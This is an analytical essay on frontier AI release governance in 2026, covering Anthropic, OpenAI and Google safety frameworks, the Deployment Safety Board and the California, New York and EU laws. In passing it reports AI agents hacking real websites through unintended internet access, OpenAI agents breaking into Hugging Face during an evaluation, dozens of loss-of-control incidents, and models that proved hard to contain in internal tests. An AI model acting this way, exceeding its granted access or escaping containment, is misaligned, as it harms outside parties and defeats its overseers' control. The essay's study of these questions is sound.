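Anthropic had a substantive reason for the amendment. The weapons threat it was concerned about involves many people using an unprotected model, and they are more likely to get one by bypassing the filters than from an employee who steals it. Few employees could steal it anyway. But Anthropic could have made the same argument months earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that weakening a requirement just before having to meet it defeats the purpose of such a policy. The amendment also spared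 the company from having to show that its security met the previous standard.

### The threshold for automating AI research

Version 2.1 of the policy set a threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how it had mitigated them. On February 10, 2026, days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced that the model had not crossed this threshold. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

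Because of that doubt, Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. A pilot report the previous autumn, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), had found a very low but not negligible risk from the company's earlier models. Anthropic thus did much of what crossing the threshold would have required, without conceding that Opus 4.6 had crossed it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in places. METR received the version it reviewed on March 3, when Opus 4.6 was already on sale.

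Two weeks after the announcement, version 3.0 dropped the entry-level threshold. Under the current text, a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must double for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is

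3 × 3 = 9 times.

Twice that rate of progress means two normal years in one, or

9 × 9 = 81 times.

Anthropic revised the wording in April to make clear that it meant twice as much progress in AI, which may take far more than twice as much output from researchers. The company said on its website that the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance. The changelog describes the revision as mostly a clarification, but with "some substantive changes".

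The July revision addressed a harder case, in which a chip shortage would slow AI's improvement to threefold a year, but help from automated researchers restores the usual ninefold gain. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, producing two threefold gains a year instead of one, but progress is no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which it intends to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. It argues that the trend may continue if other factors keep holding progress back. But those factors might also disappear, for instance when new chip factories open, and the company would then already have the automated researchers that the threshold was meant to warn about.

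This revision came as Claude was taking over more of the company's work. According to The Next Web's account of the August Risk Report, Claude wrote a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products, and the company considered its research significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's clearest tests could no longer measure improvements because the models had already reached the top scores. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

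The dispute continued with Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9. METR (2026) had examined an early version in September and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), METR then did a deeper study and estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed. The estimate alone does not establish that it was, because the threshold compares total progress with past rates. If Anthropic had agreed with him, the model would have counted as highly capable, and the policy's conditional promises to delay could have applied.

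### The threshold for novel weapons

Version 3.3 changed another threshold when models were close to it or perhaps past it. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. Since May 2026, it has covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team no longer needs one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic thought its models might significantly help such groups but did not meet the new threshold. Those models may well have met the old one.

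Anthropic says the new text follows the threat more closely, and it is in some ways more precise. Almost any good research tool could "significantly help" a laboratory, whereas an evaluator can at least check whether a team still needs a rare specialist. But a more precise criterion can also be less demanding. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries that the company now considers only that route to a weapon.

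The change has limited practical effect because crossing this threshold no longer stops a release. Anthropic would extend safeguards like its current ones to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It recommends much stronger security against theft across the industry, but does not commit to providing it alone.

The company has placed its recent models below the new threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, stated this conclusion "with some uncertainty". Tests of Mythos 5.2 in November gave mixed results. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3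 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of the threshold, but wants to know what score would have crossed it. He describes such judgments as "a function of vibes", and doubts that tests that show a modest improvement each time will warn of a sudden jump. NASA's booster team faced a similar danger when it compared the damage from each flight with damage it had already accepted.

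### Safeguards and limited releases

Anthropic's clearest restraint in 2026 concerned cyberattacks, for which the policy has no threshold. In April the company decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model's capabilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. In June Anthropic offered everyone Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and restricted access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. It kept this arrangement in November, when its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), invited organisations to apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes.

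Anthropic found an option between release and refusal by approving a model with conditions, as a regulator might approve a product. The conditions affect what customers can do. The company accepted that the September version's cybersecurity filters would block some harmless requests, and it widened the safety margin because the model had become better at hacking. It has also met one of its public safety goals almost three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters.

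The policy may have contributed to these decisions by giving safety staff a formal role and requiring the company to explain its decisions. But it did not obviously require the limits on Mythos Preview, and a company can hold back a model for other reasons, such as keeping its abilities from competitors. Amodei acknowledged that outsiders could find an ulterior motive for each of Anthropic's costly decisions, though he regards the whole record as evidence of good faith.

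The safeguards have also had gaps. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, and that it loosened the biology safeguards on one public model this year. Mowshowitz writes that Claude had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three of them, and that the company noticed only during a later review. Partly because of such incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, though it planned to keep one stronger model internal. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three weeks later.

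Mowshowitz still takes Anthropic's thresholds seriously, but he no longer reads them literally. He expects the company to change or sidestep a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below it. He thinks Anthropic's release decisions have been good so far, but he would rather it respect a threshold even when the result seems pointless, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons the rule should not apply.

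## Release decisions at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's chief executive shares the release decision with the employee in charge of its policy. OpenAI's chief executive can decide alone or delegate the decision. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, does not say in its policy which person or committee decides. Microsoft, which uses OpenAI's models in its own products, set up a joint review board with OpenAI and then tested GPT-4 on the public without the board's approval.

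### Who recommends, who decides and who can reverse

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The April 2025 version appears to remain in force.

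Before a launch, OpenAI staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the evidence that each safeguard works. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee drawn from several departments. It can ask for more tests, or recommend the launch, a more limited launch, or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and accepts whatever risk remains.

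The advisory group depends on the OpenAI leaders it advises, who appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. The chair has the final word within the group. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster", and leadership can decide without it. The group therefore can't block a launch by never finishing its review, but the chief executive can also launch a model without any recommendation.

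OpenAI's board of directors can reverse a release decision. OpenAI (2025) reported in an update for that year's Paris AI summit that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases. The committee can also demand information from management. There is no publicly known case of the board reversing a launch.

Google DeepMind's rules are in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, published in April, was still the newest in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*). Google may release a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The one-paragraph governance section says that responsibilities are clearly defined and that staff can escalate problems, but it names no official or committee. The February 2025 edition gave three internal councils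 as examples.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the update overall but calls the governance section thin. Google may well have clear internal rules, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether a safety committee or the manager responsible for the product does the certifying.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and external experts "as needed" |
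| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Who can reverse the decision | Board of directors | Governance section does not say |
| Criterion for release | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Remaining risk is at an "acceptable level" |
| If a rival releases a riskier model | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on three conditions | Google may count this as a reason why its own model adds little risk |

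Microsoft's own policy, one of twelve listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, leaves the final decision to executive officers or their delegates.

### Two readings of each criterion

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". "Minimize" could mean that OpenAI should keep adding safeguards until another one would barely reduce the risk, but "sufficiently" could mean that it may stop once the risk is low enough, even if the risk could go lower.

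Suppose 10,000 people try to get help with a biological weapon and a filter stops 99% of them, so 100 succeed. A second filter would cut that to 50, but would also block many legitimate biologists. The first reader would require the second filter, while the other might be satisfied with one.

OpenAI's framework could settle such a case because it requires staff to set a standard of effectiveness for each safeguard. But staff set these standards deployment by deployment, and OpenAI warns that its published examples are not a definitive checklist. The advisory group must also try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours the more lenient reading.

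Google's phrase, "an acceptable level", is ambiguous in a different way, because it may refer to the total risk or to the risk Google's model adds. Suppose the chance of a severe attack in a given year is 5% with the models already available and would be 5.2% if Google released its own. Someone who looks at the total may find 5.2% unacceptable, while someone who looks at the added 0.2 points may approve the release. Google's instructions for the review support the second reading, since reviewers must ask whether the *increase* in the likelihood of harm is acceptable and may consider what other public models can do.

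Google decides whether a model has reached a misuse threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI, but the review can compare it with competitors' models. A model can therefore reach the threshold and still pass the review because it is barely more dangerous than those models. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is similarly defined relative to the tools available in 2021, but the advisory group may consider the risk from other companies' models when it judges the safeguards.

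Both companies consider marginal risk, so legitimate users do not lose access to a model that adds little danger. Google admits that its judgments are partly subjective and involve "balancing safety with innovation". But neither company has published a level of risk that it would refuse to accept.

### When a rival releases a risky model

A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces it publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

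The third condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but it only partly does so. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped only 60% and still be more protective than the rival. Other developers with the same rule could do the same, and all of them could end up only slightly more protective than the worst in the industry. The first condition might prevent this, depending on how OpenAI interprets "meaningfully".

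The public announcement is a more useful check, because customers and regulators would learn of the change and could object. OpenAI does not appear to have made such an announcement. But the advisory group can also consider rivals' models in an ordinary review of safeguards, which doesn't require one.

Google does not have to announce such comparisons either, and it also applies them to security. It may accept weaker protection against theft than it recommends if that protection matches what other developers give similar models. For a model that could fully automate the work of a research team, Google recommends exceptional security but emphasises that the whole industry must adopt the same standard. Anthropic, by contrast, needs the approval of its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in its decision.

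### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created the Deployment Safety Board to review advanced models before either company released them. In late 2022, months before GPT-4 became public, Microsoft tested an early version in India through Bing. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, reports that the test bypassed the board and that Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice.

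Microsoft changed its account of the test in India after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times in June 2024. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand but had approved them later. By then people in India had already used the model, so the approval could not have protected them.

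Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that an OpenAI director learned of the test by accident, when an employee mentioned it in a hallway after a long board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had attended that meeting without telling the directors about it, according to Windows Central.

According to Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. The New Yorker reported that one of the unapproved additions let customers adapt the model to their own tasks.

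A similar dispute arose over the later GPT-4 Turbo. Hagey reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department considered a joint review unnecessary. When Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he said he had given no such advice.

Much of this evidence comes from people who supported Altman's removal in November 2023 or later criticised OpenAI. After he returned, the law firm WilmerHale investigated the removal for OpenAI and concluded that product safety concerns had not caused it. That conclusion does not contradict Toner's account, because directors can lose confidence in what an executive tells them about a review without thinking the product is dangerous. Microsoft's confirmation of the India test is stronger evidence, because the company had first denied the test and gained nothing by reversing itself.

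Microsoft suffered no publicly known penalty for the test, and it launched a GPT-4-based chatbot in Bing in February 2023. A company that sells a drug without the FDA's approval commits a federal offence, whereas the Deployment Safety Board could only refuse approval, and Microsoft had already shown that it would proceed without it.

### Short tests and late reports

Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party for GPT-4o before the safety team had tested the model. The team had less than a week to test it before the launch in May 2024. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the team but denied cutting corners. According to the Sun Journal, an OpenAI representative told reporters that the team had the full support of top executives.

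The Washington Post reported that managers had also agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already examined if the tests found anything alarming. If the report is accurate, the testers could have changed which version OpenAI released, but probably not the release date.

Testing periods became shorter still for some later models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers sometimes had only days, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI attributed part of the difference to automated tests, which it also promotes in its framework as a way to keep up with more frequent launches. Automation can make a short test as informative as a long one for known dangers, but it helps less with unexpected behaviour, which people have to notice and investigate.

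OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, also released that April, because it did not consider it a frontier model. When security researchers raised concerns, the company cited the scope of its framework, according to CyberScoop. The framework applies only to a deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not already address. OpenAI's reading is defensible, but without a safety report, outsiders lacked the evidence to check it.

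In other cases, companies published the safety report after releasing the product. OpenAI launched its research assistant, Deep Research, in early February 2025 and published the report about three weeks later. Google took about as long to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had released in March 2025 as an "experimental" model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google replied that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by outside testers. When a report comes out after the launch, people outside the company cannot use it to question the tests beforehand, even if the tests were done on time.

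Both companies have also delayed or restricted models. OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model from July to August 2025, saying it needed more safety tests. The delay made sense because a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI staff trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and the Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold.

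In September 2026 Google released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a restricted group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In October Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers misuse, loss of control and external testing. Google's framework allows this order in some cases. The company can skip the full capability assessment before a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the unnamed governance function accepts the risk.

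### Astra and the rule to halt development

Astra is the best test so far of whether OpenAI's framework restrains OpenAI. The framework's firmest rule is that when a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

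On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models only High. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also stopped many other experiments until staff could move them to more secure systems, but let some Astra training and testing continue under new controls.

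On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. According to its *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced that week that it would soon release Astra broadly, with its strongest cybersecurity abilities limited at first to trusted testers. OpenAI went from suspecting that the model was Critical to planning its general release in 25 days.

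OpenAI did not clearly break its rule. In August it had not established that Astra was Critical, and by September it had stronger safeguards. But OpenAI itself decided when the threshold had been reached, wrote the missing standard and judged whether Astra met it, so a halt under such a rule need last only until the company has written the standard.

The delay still involved more than changes to documents. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The framework probably contributed by defining a level that staff had to look for. But OpenAI also cites a security incident in July, which might have led it to slow down without any framework.

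The Financial Times and OpenAI also disagree about who was left to apply the framework. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, that same July. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Models that never reach the public

In the July incident, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI had not released the model involved, so a sign-off requirement that covers only public release, and not testing or internal use, could not have prevented the break-in.

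OpenAI's framework already went somewhat further than that. It requires safeguards during the development of models rated Critical, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour when staff make large-scale use of a model rated High for cybersecurity capability. But OpenAI admitted in August that it had not monitored every training run or other internal run in which models could use tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

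Google's framework leaves more out, since it requires a review of safeguards against misuse only for external release. For models that might automate AI research or evade human oversight, Google also reviews "high-risk" internal use, but it can continue developing the model without that review. The company argues that background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by its own employees, but this argument does not cover what a model might do by itself during a test.

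Internal use is becoming more important as companies keep their strongest models to themselves. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

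OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Outsiders cannot question the employees who hold these fears, and "many" is an imprecise count. But both replies are consistent with the report, and Anthropic identified the main weakness of treating a withheld model as safe.

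A company can also withhold a model for ordinary reasons. Anthropic told Axios in August that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that "Model 2" was one of them, but employees were using it "heavily" for coding, generating data and work by AI agents. A company gives up less by withholding a model from the public if it can still use that model to build the next one. Withholding the model protects the public from misuse by customers, but the risks of internal use remain and may grow if the model speeds up research.

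### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's framework allows any employee to raise concerns about possible violations and to request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. These rights are useful only if employees feel safe using them. In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

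Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

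The three addressed their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They warned that the company's statements had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as before, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

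The dismissals are limited evidence about release decisions, because none of the three is reported to have been dismissed for opposing a particular launch. A company also has legitimate reasons to protect confidential information, especially about security weaknesses. OpenAI had let METR investigate the July incident and publish a detailed report in August, which a company determined to silence criticism would probably not have done.

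But OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished a leak or a disagreement. Employees who don't know what information they can share may tell evaluators less than the rules allow. The advisory group and the board would then have less evidence when they next judge a model.

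## Laws that regulate the companies' own release decisions

An AI company can rewrite its safety framework at any time, but since January 2026 California can fine a large developer for breaking the version it has published. New York will be able to do much the same from January 2027, and the European Commission gained wider powers over AI models in August 2026. None of the three requires an official to approve a model before release, and only the Commission has a specific power to take one off the market.

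### California and New York

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI models. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those that also earned over $500 million in the previous year.

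*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model, and manages the risks of internal use. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It leaves each company to decide how likely a catastrophe must be before it should hold a model back.

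When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. No executive has to certify any of this personally, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley requires executives to certify company accounts. But the company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. An earlier draft, which LegiPlex summarises, would have required annual audits by independent third parties, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

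New York came closer to setting a limit of its own. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is as vague as "acceptable", but a court would have decided what it meant. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's. She signed the last of them in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Developers must still publish safety plans, but IAPP notes that they no longer have to do so before releasing a model.

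The New York act is stricter than California's in that it creates an office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, with authority to write rules. This authority may matter later, because the FDA used rules of this kind to turn "substantial evidence" into a real test. It is too early to know how far the new office will go.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Like the American laws, the act doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable.

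A developer can show that it complies by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused.

The code's safety chapter requires each company to sign off on a model's risks before releasing it. The company defines levels of risk in measurable terms, adds a safety margin and determines whether the model's risks are acceptable. If they are not, it may not release the model. If it does release the model, it must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, explaining why it went ahead and what would make that reasoning fail. The company therefore writes the criterion and certifies that its own model meets it, but a regulator sees its reasons.

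The AI Office also has some protection against companies that exploit loose wording. The code states that "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation is particularly important" (quoted in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*), so a company that follows the wording of a commitment while defeating its purpose would have a weaker case.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and order a company to fix problems. It can also make a company withdraw its model, as Gao (2026) notes in the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But the Commission does not have to use any of these powers before a launch, and if it does nothing, the model goes on sale. American drug law worked similarly before 1962, except that the FDA had 60 days to object.

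| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who sets acceptable risk | The company | The company | The company, which must justify it to the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
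| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a release | No specific power | No specific power | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European penalty is €600 million, hundreds of times the American maximum for a single violation.

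### Do these laws harden promises or reward vague ones?

All three laws let a company write its own standard, then hold it responsible for following that standard or describing it truthfully. Supporters can argue that this makes promises harder to break. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of safety tests three days late and faced no penalty. Today, California could sue a large developer that missed a deadline in its legally required framework. The developer also couldn't drop the deadline quietly, because it must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and give its reasons.

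The counterargument is that an exact promise is easier to break. A company that promises tests every three months violates the law if it runs them three days late, while one that promises "regular" tests probably does not. Neither American law penalises a company for promising too little, as long as its framework covers the required subjects. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise replacing numbers with words such as "appropriate".

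A dispute in February 2026 illustrates both arguments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law, that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. Before SB 53, OpenAI would have been accused only of breaking a promise, so the law did make the accusation more serious. But OpenAI's defence relied on vague wording that it had written itself. California has announced no action over the release.

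The small size of the American fines weakens both arguments. A company that earns billions has little financial reason to obey its framework, or to write a looser one, to avoid a $1 million penalty. Bad publicity and shareholder lawsuits may give it a stronger reason to do both.

### How companies reworded their frameworks

If the laws reward vagueness, frameworks should have become vaguer after the laws took effect. Anthropic's became vaguer in one important way when the company dropped its commitment to hold back dangerous models, less than eight weeks after SB 53 came into force. The reasons it gave did not include legal exposure.

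The same revision also made some promises more exact, such as the deadlines for Risk Reports and outside reviews. A court could easily check those commitments, but they mainly cover what the company must write and who must read it, rather than when it must refuse to release a model.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. A breach of the voluntary policy is therefore not automatically a breach of SB 53, although a misleading statement about it could be. This makes the February revision of that policy weaker evidence that the law encouraged vagueness, because Anthropic had less legal reason to loosen a document that California does not directly enforce. But this separation also lets a company put its more ambitious promises in a document that the state cannot hold it to.

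The other companies provide less evidence. OpenAI's current framework, which includes a clause on lowering safeguards after a rival's release, dates from April 2025, before any of these laws applied. Google removed the names of its internal councils between February 2025 and April 2026, possibly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic began loosening its own policy in 2024. Companies were evidently willing to weaken their commitments without a legal reason, so the laws explain at most part of the change.

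### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says the requests went to more than 30 companies but gives the date as September 1.

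The office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into outside organisations during tests. It did so after finding the companies' voluntary documents insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

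The AI Act may not apply to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the act covers models that escape from testing. The act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, which favours the companies. However, signatories to the code are expected to manage risks throughout a model's development. If the exemption applies, the EU's strongest powers would not cover the internal use that OpenAI and Anthropic employees were worried about in November.

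The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or withdrawn any model by early December. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and requests for information normally come before anything stronger. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged the EU to be ready to impose fines and remove models from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

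No penalty under California's SB 53 is publicly known, and New York's act is not yet in force. California Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in, relying on the state's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

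SB 53 may have been hard to use in this case. It requires a company to report a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, or if the model deceives its developer and this materially increases catastrophic risk. Whether the break-in met the second condition is open to argument. Bonta can still allege a violation of SB 53 in an unfair competition case, because unfair competition law also prohibits unlawful business practices, but press accounts of the complaint mention no such claim.

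The older laws carry smaller fines but broader remedies. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count the violations quite differently. The larger threat is that California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices and wants a judge to order it to change them. Such an order could restrict how OpenAI trains and tests its models, which no official can do under SB 53.

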